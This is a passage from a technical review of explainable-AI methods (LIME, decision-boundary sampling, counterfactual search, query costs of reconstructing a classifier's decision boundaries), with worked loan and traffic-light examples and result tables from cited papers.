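Their remedy is to count how many examples each rule decides and delete the rules that decide the fewest, as long as fidelity on those examples stays within a set tolerance. With no tolerance, the rule sets shrank by 5% to 16% on average, depending on the explainer, so a fair number of rules had decided no examples. With a tolerance of 5%, they shrank by 31% to 45% and contradictions fell by 32% to 47%, while the average F1 on test cases fell by less than 0.1%. On the most difficult task, an artificial data set called autouniv, 30% to 50% of cases still satisfied rules for more than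 one class.

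## How are examples chosen to explain a single prediction?

CFIRE builds its rules from explanations of single cases, but someone refused a loan wants only the explanation of their own case. A local surrogate is enough for that, though someone must choose where to sample and how widely. LIME samples around the input itself, while some later methods first find the nearest decision boundary and sample there. The two approaches gave opposite results for the same measurement in one heart patient.

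### How LIME builds a local surrogate

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It has four steps:

1. Create artificial inputs by randomly changing the features.
2. Query the target network on each one and record its score.
3. Give each input a weight that shrinks with its distance from $x_0$, the input to be explained.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

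Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, write the choice of surrogate as

$$\underset{g}{\arg\min}\; L(f, g, \pi_{x_0}) + \Omega(g)$$

where $L$ is the surrogate's error under the weights $\pi_{x_0}$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity.

The formula leaves open how to create the inputs. The LIME software draws numerical features from a normal distribution with the mean and variances of the training data, according to Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*. The sample is therefore centred on the average case, and only the weights make it local. With $d$ features, each measured in standard deviations, they are

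$$\pi_{x_0}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_0\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 0.75\sqrt{d}$$

These weights hardly distinguish near samples from far ones when there are many features. With 32 independent features and $x_0$ at the average, the samples' squared distances from $x_0$ have a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 8, while $\sigma^2$ is 18. A sample whose squared distance is one standard deviation below the mean gets a weight of 0.26, and one whose squared distance is one standard deviation above it gets 0.11. Neither sample is close to $x_0$, and the nearer one counts only about two and a half times as much as the other.

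### A sample that barely crosses the boundary

Narrowing the sample creates a different problem. Suppose a bank's network gives an applicant with an income of 60,000 and debts of 20,000 a score of 0.8, and the bank approves scores above 0.5. Near these values, every extra 10,000 of income adds 0.1 to the score. Debts make no difference until they reach 29,800, where the score drops to 0.1.

An investigator draws inputs evenly from a square that extends 10,000 to either side of the applicant in both features, and fits a linear model to their scores, weighting every input equally. Only 1% of the inputs fall on the far side of the boundary. The table shows the regression's results and what they would be if the same square were centred on the boundary.

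| Centre of the sample | Inputs refused | Effect of 10,000 more income | Effect of 10,000 more debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 1% | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| The boundary, at debts of 29,800 | 50% | +0.05 | −0.53 |

According to the first surrogate, income matters about five times as much as debts, and the applicant could take on another 141,000 of debt before being refused, whereas the network would refuse after another 9,800. The surrogate still has 99% fidelity on its own sample because it approves everybody in the square. It is a fair description of how the score varies around the applicant, but it is almost useless for finding out what would change the decision. In the second surrogate, debts matter ten times as much as income.

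### Moving the sample to the boundary

Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that an explanation of a classifier should depend only on its decision boundary. Someone refused a mortgage may not care that a better credit score would have cut their estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but they probably care what would have led to approval. Classifiers' probability estimates are also often badly calibrated, because developers usually optimise for correct decisions rather than accurate probabilities.

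Their method, decision boundary approximation (DBA), starts by looking for the boundary:

1. Take the $k$ training examples closest to $x_0$ that belong to the opposite class.
2. Bisect the line from $x_0$ to each of them, and keep the closest boundary point found, $x_b$.
3. For each feature, make two copies of $x_b$, one with that feature raised by $\alpha$ and one with it lowered by $\alpha$. The step is $\alpha = r\,\lVert x_b - x_0\rVert$, so it grows with the distance to the boundary.
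4. Create new points as random weighted averages of all these copies, and query the network for its decision on each.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the decisions. Its coefficients $\hat\beta$ point in the direction that should change the decision soonest.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a range of values of $r$, and keep the direction in which a straight line from $x_0$ reaches the boundary first.

Step 2 uses bisection, so it takes little computation however many features there are. Step 4 avoids filling a sphere around $x_b$, which would require a number of points that grows exponentially with the number of features. The weighted averages stay close to $x_b$ because the raised and lowered copies of each feature largely cancel out. With ten features, a typical point differs from $x_b$ by only about 7% of $\alpha$ in each feature, which may be why the useful range of $r$ extends up to 10.

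Vlassopoulos and colleagues compared DBA with LIME by following each surrogate's direction from $x_0$ and measuring the distance to the boundary, where shorter is better.

| Data | Target model | Distance, DBA | Distance, LIME | LIME directions that never reached the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons (artificial) | support vector machine | 0.67 | 0.81 | not given |
| Heart disease | support vector machine | 1.18 | 1.30 | not given |
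| Abalone | neural network | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Accent recognition | neural network | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0% |
| Breast cancer | random forest | 2.03 | 2.57 | 2.2% |
| Arrhythmia | boosted trees | 1.03 | 2.92 | 9.9% |

DBA did better in every comparison, but step 6 selects for exactly this distance, while LIME aims to match the scores around $x_0$. DBA's advantage on the two neural networks was a modest 10% to 13%.

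A test with a known boundary is more convincing. Vlassopoulos and colleagues defined two classes of artificial flowers by two linear conditions on measurements such as petal length, then compared each surrogate's coefficients with the true ones. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, DBA scored 0.998 against the condition it matched better, and LIME 0.773. For a network that classified pictures of the flowers, the scores were 0.925 and 0.719. With pictures, DBA searches in a compressed representation that a second network learns, and expresses its result in attributes that people have labelled. DBA showed that open mouths and blurred photographs also influenced the decisions of a network trained to recognise smiling women, as did a version of LIME adapted to the same attributes.

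The moons data consist of two interlocking crescents, so the boundary between them is curved. Here LIME sampled enough points on both sides of the boundary, about half on each, but the straight line it fitted averaged over a long stretch of the curve. The fit also favoured classifying points of $x_0$'s own class correctly, because those points tend to be closer to $x_0$ and so have more weight.

The heart patient shows that the choice of where to sample can matter in practice. In DBA's surrogate, a higher count of major vessels (one of the measurements in the heart data) pushed the classifier strongly towards predicting heart disease, while in LIME's surrogate it pushed strongly the other way. Both could be correct, since one describes the nearest boundary and the other describes the scores around the patient. But a doctor who saw only one of them could not tell that the answer depended on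 where the sample was.

### Reconstructing every boundary nearby

DBA describes one stretch of boundary, and others may be almost as close. *EXPLORE* (Heinrich, Krapf and Miethaner, 2024) gives an example from a network that uses five measurements to classify the health of a fetus as normal, suspect or pathological. Like DBA, a method called ROLEX looks between the case and a nearby training example of another class. It captured one boundary near one fetus's measurements and missed three others. At one of the missed boundaries, slightly fewer contractions would have changed the prediction to "pathological".

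EXPLORE reconstructs all the boundaries in a chosen neighbourhood. It relies on a property of networks whose hidden units output their weighted total if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay above zero, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs. The method has three main steps:

1. Divide the neighbourhood into regions $A_u$ in which the same units are active.
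2. In each region, write the network as $f(x) = T_u x + c_u$.
3. Find where the outputs for two classes are equal and no other class has a higher output. These flat pieces are the decision boundary, and together they enclose the areas that belong to each class.

The result is exact for networks of this type and approximate for networks with smooth squashing functions. However, computing it requires the network's weights, not just the ability to query it, so EXPLORE can't explain a network that someone else hosts.

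Heinrich and colleagues measured local fidelity on random inputs near each test case, counting only cases with a boundary nearby.

| Data | LIME | ROLEX | EXPLORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal health (3 classes) | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Loans (6 classes) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Reoffending (8 classes) | 0.28 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

EXPLORE scores perfectly by construction, because it rewrites the network instead of approximating it. The other two columns are more informative because they show how poorly a single simple surrogate can fit even a small neighbourhood, especially when there are many classes.

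A complete list of boundary pieces would be hard to read, so Heinrich and colleagues summarise it by the share of the neighbourhood that belongs to each class and the distance to the nearest boundary. They apply both measures to a healthy fetus that the network had wrongly classified as suspect. The neighbourhood was split almost evenly between "normal" and "suspect". Lowering the baseline heart rate by 0.4 beats per minute was enough to change the prediction, while raising it would have taken an increase of 9.9 beats per minute. These one-feature distances are easy to interpret, but the overall distance of 0.30 is harder because it combines beats per minute with contractions per 1,000 seconds and would change if either were measured in different units.

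The computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of linear regions in the neighbourhood. It took a few seconds per case for networks with five or six inputs.

### Spending fewer queries

DBA needs only the network's decisions, but it has to query the network many times. In the flower experiments, it searched 1,000 lines and drew 500 points for each of 28 values of $r$. If each bisection takes ten steps, one explanation takes about 24,000 queries. This hardly matters for a small network on the investigator's own computer, but it does if the network's owner charges for every query.

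Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, reduce the number to a few dozen when the goal is a single counterfactual. Their method assumes that a smooth score lies behind the decisions, even if the system never reveals it. It estimates this score with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of uncertainty for every possible input. The search works like this:

1. Query about 30 starting inputs and fit the Gaussian process to the decisions.
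2. Assign every candidate $x$ a cost, which is low if $x$ is close to $x_0$ and its estimated score is close to 0.5.
3. Query the candidate with the highest expected improvement, meaning the largest average reduction below the best cost so far.
4. Refit the Gaussian process, increase the penalty for being away from the boundary, and return to step 2.
5. When the search settles, scan the estimated boundary for the point closest to $x_0$. This scan uses only the Gaussian process and needs no queries.

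In symbols, the core of the cost is

$$J(x) = d(x, x_0) + \lambda\,\lvert \hat f(x) - 0.5\rvert$$

where $\hat f$ is the estimated score and $\lambda$ is the growing penalty. Further terms discourage changes to many features at once and exclude candidates that look nothing like real data. Uncertainty enters through step 3. A candidate with a mediocre estimate can still be worth a query if the estimate might be badly wrong.

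In each test where Guerrero and Rojas explained one fixed case 100 times, ACE averaged between 54 and 78 queries. BayCon, an earlier method that also guides its search with a surrogate, averaged between 772 and 3,715. Growing Spheres, which samples in larger and larger shells around $x_0$ until the decision flips, needed far more queries on most data sets but often ended up much closer to $x_0$. The table shows results for the first of the two cases for each data set with only numerical features.

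| Data | Queries, ACE | Queries, Growing Spheres | Distance, ACE | Distance, Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 71 | 28,013 | 34.1 | 5.5 |
| Breast cancer | 60 | 40,883 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| Software defects (KC2) | 56 | 139,093 | 627 | 28 |
| Blood donation | 54 | 6,313 | 2,036 | 1.2 |

Guerrero and Rojas call Growing Spheres' advantage in distance on the diabetes and software data slight, but these figures don't support that description. However, the distances are in raw units, so features with large values dominate them. In a second test with 100 different cases and normalised features, ACE found closer counterfactuals than Growing Spheres on three of the four data sets and more distant ones on blood donation.

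Wherever ACE overshot the boundary, it seems possible to find a closer counterfactual by bisecting between $x_0$ and the one it found, using about ten more queries.

The targets in these tests were random forests. Guerrero and Rojas used a neural network only in a demonstration on one 784-pixel image of a handwritten 8. ACE changed the image so that the network classified it as a 9, which took 59 queries, including 50 starting points.

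A counterfactual is a single input, but estimating feature weights requires a sample. BayesLIME, which Slack and co-authors published in 2021, replaces LIME's linear regression with a Bayesian one, which gives a measure of uncertainty for each coefficient and prediction. Its focused sampling more often queries the network at inputs where the regression's prediction is least certain, to estimate the coefficients precisely with fewer queries than random sampling needs.

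This doesn't lead the sample to the boundary, however. In a Bayesian linear regression, the variance of the prediction at a candidate $z$ has the form

$$s^2\left(1 + z^\top V z\right)$$

where $s^2$ is the same for all candidates and $V$ depends on the locations and weights of the earlier queries. The network's answers affect only $s^2$, so they have no influence on which candidate ranks highest. In the loan example, this rule would favour the corners of the square around the applicant whether or not the decision changed there. Focused sampling gives a more precise estimate of the surrogate that LIME was already fitting, but if that surrogate hides the role of debts, a more precise version will hide it too.

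### Changing the sample's shape or the surrogate

More recent methods try to match the scores around $x_0$ better than LIME does. LEMON, a 2023 method, uses N-ball sampling, which draws inputs directly from the neighbourhood instead of drawing them everywhere and giving distant ones less weight. It picks a random direction $s$ and a random radius $r$, then queries $x_0 + r s$. The distribution of the radius follows LIME's weights, so close inputs are more common and every query has full weight.

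Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, combine this sampling with a piecewise-linear surrogate, which they call HF-LIME. The surrogate is a sum of hinge functions such as $\max(0, x_j - t)$, which are zero up to a threshold $t$ and then rise in a straight line, so its slope can change where the network's does. For example, it can give debt no weight up to a certain level and a large weight above it.

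They report that HF-LIME's error was 65% lower than LIME's on average and 32% lower than LEMON's. These averages include three types of target model. Here are the errors for the neural networks alone, at LIME's default width:

| Data | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Credit | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
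| Liver | 0.471 | 0.297 | 0.269 |
| Average (derived) | 0.569 | 0.253 | 0.241 |

For the neural networks, the sampling cut the average error by 56%, and the hinges cut the remaining error by another 5%. The hinges helped more with random forests, whose scores change in jumps, removing a further 38%. The test somewhat favours LEMON and HF-LIME because its inputs came from the same distribution as N-ball sampling. Even so, an investigator explaining a neural network should probably change the sample before making the surrogate more complicated.

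Bouyahia and Kalogeratos change only LIME's surrogate. They fit an ordinary decision tree to LIME's weighted sample and convert it into a small network, a neural decision tree, in which each yes-or-no split becomes a gradual transition, $\tanh(\gamma u)$, where $u$ is the distance from the threshold and $\gamma$ sets the steepness. They then adjust all the splits together to match the target's scores more closely. The target was a network with four hidden layers. The neural decision tree matched its scores better than both a linear surrogate and an ordinary tree on seven of eight data sets, and the linear model was best on the eighth, Ames house prices. On California house prices, the neural decision tree scored 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.89 for the ordinary tree and 0.30 for the linear model.

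Although the match was better, explanations of the same case varied more from run to run, especially on handwritten digits, where the average similarity between runs was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the linear model. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation raises the chance of finding an especially faithful explanation, but a user who runs the method only once may not get that explanation.

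The surrogate is also harder to read than they suggest. They say a person can still trace a path from the root to a leaf, but they set $\gamma$ to 1. At that setting, an input 0.1 above a threshold produces a signal of about 0.1, whereas an ordinary tree would produce 1. Unless the later adjustment makes the splits much sharper, every case goes partly down both branches, and no single path accounts for the prediction.

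### How large should the neighbourhood be?

All these methods depend on what counts as local. Suppose the bank that refuses incomes below 42,000 also refuses those above 500,000, and an applicant earns 25,000. The bank refuses everyone within 5,000 of that income, so a surrogate that always predicts "refuse" is perfectly accurate there but explains nothing. A neighbourhood of 20,000 on either side includes the threshold the applicant needs to reach. One that extends to 600,000 also includes the upper threshold, which is irrelevant to this applicant but still affects a surrogate limited to one line.

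Shrestha and colleagues consider LIME's default width too large to be local, since it exceeds one standard deviation with two or more features. The errors they report fall sharply in smaller neighbourhoods. For the network on the diabetes data, HF-LIME's error was 0.139 at the default width and 0.001 at a width of 0.1. But a network's score usually changes very little within a tenth of a standard deviation, so predicting a constant might have given almost as low an error. A low error in a tiny neighbourhood is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate has captured anything of interest.

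DBA avoids a fixed width by scaling its sample to the distance between $x_0$ and the boundary. It has a boundary to describe whenever the training data contain an example that the network classifies differently from $x_0$. But for an applicant far from any boundary, the surrogate describes how the network treats people quite unlike them. This supports the LIME view, because someone checking whether the score responds sensibly to small changes needs to know what happens near the applicant.

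The problem is easier to see with rules, because two rules can contradict each other. *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations* (Bobek and Mozolewski, 2026) points out that neighbourhoods of different sizes or shapes can yield different rules for the same case. Rules for neighbouring cases can also conflict, even though each is valid where it was learned. Local explainers usually leave the neighbourhood out of the final rule, so "if income is below 42,000, refuse" seems to apply to all applicants.

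To reduce contradictions, they find pairs of rules that overlap but predict different classes, and add a condition that narrows the more general one. On six data sets, this lowered their measure of contradiction by about 11% on average and left the rules' accuracy almost unchanged. In a coal-mining application, where they treated experts' rules as fixed and narrowed only the extracted ones, contradictions fell by 69%. The user chooses the size of the neighbourhood in which to look for conflicts.

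The neighbourhood is easier to choose once the question is specific. Heinrich and colleagues recommend limiting it to changes that could happen. For a patient, this means holding age fixed and allowing only realistic changes in the other measurements. An applicant who could raise their income by 20,000 but not by 500,000 would get an explanation that includes the lower threshold and leaves out the upper one. Printing the range of allowed changes next to the rule would also prevent readers from applying the rule to everybody else.

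## How many queries does coverage cost?

Explaining one prediction requires only the boundary near that input, but explaining the whole network requires every boundary, including any in places nobody thought to look. A complete set of critical pairs would describe the network's decisions exactly, but confirming that the set is complete usually takes far more queries than finding the pairs.

### When critical pairs are enough

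Suppose each feature has a finite number of levels, so that the input space is a grid, and two grid points are neighbours if they differ by one level in one feature. An investigator who has every critical pair on this grid, plus the decision at one point, can work out all the other decisions without another query:

1. Start at the point with the known decision.
2. Step to a neighbour. If the two points form a critical pair, read the new decision from the record. If not, the decision stays the same.
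3. Continue until the walk has reached every point.

In *S2*, Dasarathy, Nowak and Zhu (2015) make the same observation about any graph (a set of points joined by links). Learning the labels of all the points amounts to finding every link whose two ends have different labels.

The "if not" in step 2 is the part that takes many queries. When the record contains no critical pair for two neighbours, the investigator may have queried both and got the same decision, or may not have queried both. It is safe to carry the decision over only in the first case. If the network could behave in any way, a guarantee would require querying every grid point, because a network that differed only at a single unqueried point would give the same outputs at all the others. Using fewer queries therefore requires an assumption about how the network behaves between the queried points.

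### Pricing the traffic-light sweep

RICE's probe used 303 queries to cover 300 pairs of neighbours, only three of which were critical. Paçacı and colleagues suggest that logarithmic search, such as bisection, or a step size that adapts to the network would be much more efficient.

One such plan is to query each light at both endpoints and the midpoint, then bisect wherever two adjacent answers differ. Each gap is 50 steps wide, so six halvings are enough to reduce it to one step.

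| Light | Answers at 0.00, 0.50 and 1.00 | Gaps to bisect | Queries at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | stop, stop, go | 1 | 9 |
| Amber | go, stop, go | 2 | 15 |
| Green | go, go, go | 0 | 3 |

The total is 27 queries instead of 303, and the plan finds the same three critical pairs.

Leaving out the midpoint would reduce the total further, to 13 queries: six for the end points and seven to bisect the red range. But the investigator would miss the entire stopping zone on amber, because both end points there return "go" and leave nothing to bisect. A surrogate built on these answers would be wrong at 70 of the 101 amber distances.

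The midpoint finds the stopping zone only because the zone happens to include 0.50. All three starting points would have missed a zone from 0.09 to 0.49. The 27 queries are also weak evidence about green, since the network could brake between 0.20 and 0.30 on green and still produce the same three outputs. Eleven evenly spaced starting points per light would find any zone at least ten grid distances long and raise the total to at most 45 queries, but only the full sweep rules out shorter zones.

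Paçacı and colleagues consider such shortcuts acceptable because random inputs can always test the final program against the network. That test would quickly expose a program that ignores the amber zone, but it takes many queries when the missing zone is small.

### What happens when the number of inputs grows

Three of the traffic-light network's four inputs are either on or off. If all four were continuous, 101 levels of each would make $101^4$ grid points, or about 104 million. At a million queries per second, querying them all would still take less than two minutes. With ten continuous inputs, it would take about 3.5 million years at the same resolution and speed.

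Bisection removes only one dimension from this problem. For example, if a network has two continuous inputs and a straight boundary that crosses each row of a 101 × 101 grid once, bisecting each row separately takes nine queries per row (two at the end points and seven between them). That is 909 queries in total, compared with 10,201 for a full sweep.

Dasarathy and colleagues do better with an algorithm called S² (for "shortest shortest path"), which takes advantage of the fact that critical pairs tend to be close together:

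1. Query random points until two of them have different labels.
2. Among all the paths between points with different labels, take the shortest and query its midpoint.
3. When two neighbours turn out to have different labels, record the pair and remove the link between them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no path joins two points with different labels. Then return to step 1, until the budget runs out.

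After the first critical pair, the shortest remaining path is a detour through the next row, so the next pair takes only two more queries. Continuing row by row along the straight boundary, the algorithm would need about 210 queries before returning to random sampling. Any method would need at least 202 queries to record all 101 pairs, because it must query both members of each pair.

The number of queries also depends on the choice of links. *GALAXY* (2022) compares two small graphs. Finding every critical pair takes at least seven queries in one and two in the other.

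Even with the best search, the number of queries grows with the size of the boundary. With four continuous inputs, a flat boundary across the grid has $101^3$ critical pairs, just over a million, and recording them all would take about two million queries. An investigator with many inputs has to leave out most of the pairs and estimate the boundary between the rest.

### Why changing one input at a time explores so little

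A cheaper plan starts from a central case and varies one input at a time. With ten inputs and 101 levels, that takes 1,001 queries. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, offer a geometric argument against it. Scale the inputs so that the input space is a cube with the starting case at its centre. No query in the plan is more than half a side away from the centre, so they all lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. With $d$ inputs, the ball fills this share of the cube:

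$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,\Gamma(d/2 + 1)}$$

For an even number of inputs, $\Gamma(d/2+1)$ is the factorial of $d/2$, so with ten inputs the share is $\pi^5/(2^{10} \cdot 5!)$.

| Inputs | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% |
| 3 | 52.4% |
| 5 | 16.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

Saltelli concludes that varying ten factors one at a time leaves 99.75% of the input space unexplored, and compares this to being totally blind to what the model does when all its inputs can vary freely.

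The figure overstates the plan's coverage, since the queries don't fill even the ball but all lie on ten lines through its centre. An unexplored region is a problem, though, only if the network behaves unexpectedly there. If the boundary were perfectly flat and crossed all ten lines, the ten crossings would determine its position everywhere. But the plan never changes two inputs together, so it can't reveal whether the boundary is flat. It fails on the logical function AND for the same reason.

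Saltelli recommends spreading the points as uniformly as possible over all the combinations of input values. This is sensible, but a uniform sample in ten dimensions is also sparse. Halving the range of each input divides the cube into 1,024 compartments, so the 1,001 queries are too few to have a point in each.

### How much do adaptive queries save?

If the boundary is smooth, an investigator can locate it at some points and interpolate between them. Castro and Nowak (2008), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, calculate how quickly the error can fall as the number of queries grows. They compare passive learning, where the learner fixes all the inputs in advance (as in a sweep), with active learning, where each query can depend on the earlier answers (as in bisection).

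With one feature and a single threshold, $n$ bisection queries reduce the error to at most $2^{-(n+1)}$, while the error of passive learning falls only in proportion to $1/n$. With $d$ features, they consider boundaries that give one feature as a smooth function of the others, like an income threshold that depends on an applicant's debts and age. A number $\alpha$ measures the smoothness. It is 2 for a boundary whose slope changes gradually, and higher for smoother ones. For a network that always gives the same input the same decision, their formulas reduce to

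$$\text{active error} \sim n^{-\alpha/(d-1)}, \qquad \text{passive error} \sim n^{-\alpha/(d-1+\alpha)}$$

where the error is the share of evenly spread inputs on which surrogate and network disagree. Turning the formulas round gives the number of queries needed for an error of $\varepsilon$:

$$n_{\text{active}} \sim \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-1)/\alpha}, \qquad n_{\text{passive}} \sim \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-1)/\alpha\, +\, 1}$$

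So active learning reduces the number of queries by a factor of about $1/\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of features. The table applies this to an error of 1% and a smoothness of 2. It leaves out constant factors, so the figures show how the number of queries grows and are not estimates for a real network.

| Features | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1 million |
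| 11 | 10 billion | 1 trillion |

Reducing the number of queries a hundredfold makes coverage practical when there are only a handful of features. With eleven features, both query counts are far too large unless the boundary is much smoother or depends on only a few of the features.

The strategy behind the active rate places a grid of lines across the input space, searches along each line for the point where the decision changes, and fits polynomials to those points. This works only if every line crosses the boundary exactly once, which excludes the amber light. Castro and Nowak acknowledge that such boundaries may seem artificial. The method also requires the smoothness to be known in advance, and they name arbitrary boundaries of unknown smoothness as a key open problem. Dasarathy and colleagues later proved that S² comes close to the best possible rate for another class of boundaries.

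Noisy answers reduce active learning's advantage. In the one-feature case, if the probability of each answer changes steadily as the input crosses the threshold, the best error rates are $n^{-1}$ for active learning and $n^{-2/3}$ for passive. If answers near the boundary are practically coin tosses, active learning has almost no advantage. According to *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021), seemingly minor differences in assumptions about noise can determine whether active learning can reduce the number of queries at all. Noise hardly matters for an ordinary classifier with fixed weights, but it would for a system that generates its answers partly at random.

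### What if every query returned the nearest counterfactual?

Some systems give more than a decision. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, consider one that also returns the closest input with a different decision. The straight line from an input to its closest counterfactual meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, so one answer reveals both a point on the boundary and the boundary's direction there. If the region of approvals is convex, meaning that it has no dents, an investigator can reconstruct it as follows:

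1. Submit random inputs and collect the closest counterfactuals.
2. Draw a flat plane through each counterfactual, at a right angle to the line from the original input.
3. Predict approval for every input that lies on the approved side of all the planes.

For the circle of radius 0.5 that Engelbrecht used, four evenly spaced tangents form a square whose area exceeds the circle's by 0.215. Eight tangents form an octagon and reduce the excess to 0.043, about a fifth as much.

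Dissanayake and Dutta prove that, for a large number $n$ of counterfactuals, the expected error is of the order of

$$n^{-2/(d-1)}$$

Halving the error therefore multiplies the number of counterfactuals needed by $2^{(d-1)/2}$, which is 2 with three features and 32 with eleven. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% takes 10 times as many counterfactuals with three features and 100,000 times as many with eleven.

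The theorem requires a convex region, a boundary with a continuous second derivative, exact closest counterfactuals for independent random inputs, and an error measured on evenly spread inputs. In tests on spherical boundaries, the error fell faster than the formula predicts. Dissanayake and Dutta note that concave boundaries are generally harder and need denser queries.

The exponent is the same as Castro and Nowak's active rate for a smoothness of 2. Even when the direction of the boundary is known at each point, the number of queries needed still grows with the number of features. An investigator who can only ask for decisions also has to search for each closest counterfactual. ACE took between 54 and 78 queries on average to find one approximate counterfactual, so finding 1,000 would take more than 50,000 queries.

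### Searching for the fewest changes

The number of queries needed to find a single counterfactual depends on how much structure the network has. The obvious way to find one that changes the fewest features is to try changing each feature on its own, then every pair of features, and so on. If there are 1,000 yes-or-no features and the smallest counterfactual changes two of them, this can take 500,500 queries.

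Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, prove that much less is enough if the model is monotone, which means that raising a feature can only ever push the decision in one direction. Their bound depends on a quantity that they also call sensitivity, although it is a count and not a slope. For a given input, count the features that could flip the decision on their own. The sensitivity $S$ is the largest such count for any input. If the nearest counterfactual changes $\Delta$ of the $d$ features, their algorithm needs

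$$S^{O(\Delta)} \cdot \log d$$

queries, whereas trying all the combinations takes $d^{O(\Delta)}$. The number of features now enters only through its logarithm. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better.

Changing many features at once can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose a model's decision depends on only one of 1,000 yes-or-no features. Switching on half the features shows which half contains the important one, and repeating this identifies it in ten queries. Changing one feature per query might take 1,000. Blanc and colleagues prove that any search in which each new query differs from an earlier one by a single feature can run into this problem. Their algorithm moves through a decision tree that represents the model exactly, but builds only the path the given input follows and the paths that branch off from it in a few places.

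Monotonicity also helps with the AND problem. Suppose a network with thirty yes-or-no features outputs 1 only when ten particular features are all on, and the investigator starts with all thirty off. Flipping one, two or three features never changes the output. Switching on all thirty does, and the investigator can then switch them off one by one, turning a feature back on if the output returns to 0. This takes 31 queries and isolates the ten features. For other monotone models, the same procedure finds a set of changes from which none can be dropped without losing the flip in output, though it's not always the smallest such set.

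Most networks are not guaranteed to be monotone. A bank that approves an income of 400,000 and refuses 600,000 violates monotonicity, and so does the amber light. Blanc and colleagues report no experiments, and their bound can't be converted into a number of queries because it has an unspecified constant in the exponent. Since the search counts the changed features, not the size of the changes, the investigator would still have to bisect to turn the result into a critical pair.

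### Regions that no query has entered

Refining a boundary can't reveal a separate region that no query has entered. Even S² follows only the boundaries that its random queries have found. Dasarathy and colleagues therefore include the size of the smallest region among the three quantities that determine a problem's difficulty. The others are the size of the boundary and how tightly its critical pairs cluster.

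The cost of entering an unknown region is easy to calculate. If the region covers a share $p$ of the inputs, one random query misses it with probability $1 - p$, and $n$ independent queries all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this must be no more than 0.05:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

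| Share of inputs in the region | Random queries for a 95% chance | 3/p |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 |

TREPAN's threshold of 59 identical answers comes from the same formula with $p$ at 5%. The formula also works in reverse. If 300 random queries turn up nothing unusual, the investigator has good reason to believe that any single hidden region covers less than about 1% of the inputs, but has no evidence against smaller regions.

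The number of features can affect the number of queries only through $p$. If a region is limited to a tenth of the range of each of two features, it covers 1% of the input space, so about 300 queries should find it, even if the network has fifty other features. If it is limited to a tenth of the range of each of ten features, finding it would take 30 billion queries.

This gives random inputs an advantage over a coarse grid. A grid with two levels for each of ten features has 1,024 points but only two different incomes, and it misses any refusal zone that lies between them. The same number of random inputs has 1,024 different incomes and would almost certainly hit a zone that covers 1% of the income range.

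The share $p$ depends on where the inputs come from. The region where the model refuses incomes above 500,000 contains half of the incomes sampled evenly from 0 to a million, but perhaps one in ten thousand real applicants. Finding that region by sampling past applicants would then take about 30,000 queries, while five evenly spread queries would probably hit it.

Finding several regions costs more than finding one, but only slightly. Dissanayake and Dutta give a bound of this kind for networks whose decision boundary consists of flat pieces. If there are $k$ pieces, and each is the closest piece of boundary for at least a share $v$ of the inputs, then $n$ random inputs with their closest counterfactuals reveal all the pieces with a probability of at least

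$$1 - k(1-v)^n$$

Covering all 100 pieces with 95% probability takes 757 inputs if each piece has a share of 1%, compared with 299 for a single piece. Dissanayake and Dutta acknowledge that they can't say exactly what $k$ and $v$ are for a given network.

### Dividing the budget between exploring and refining

Suppose an investigator can make 300 queries and uses ten to refine each boundary crossing, which narrows the gap around it to about a thousandth of its original width. The network may also have a hidden region that covers 1% of the inputs.

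| Exploring | Refining | Chance of entering the region | Crossings refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| 200 | 100 | 87% | 10 |
| 100 | 200 | 63% | 20 |
| 30 | 270 | 26% | 27 |

For a network like the traffic-light one, which has only three crossings, nearly all the queries should go to exploration. Ten queries per crossing are enough, since another ten on the same crossing would improve fidelity by at most a tenth of a percentage point. For a curved boundary in several dimensions, exploration should get a smaller share because a surrogate needs many crossings to reproduce the boundary's shape.

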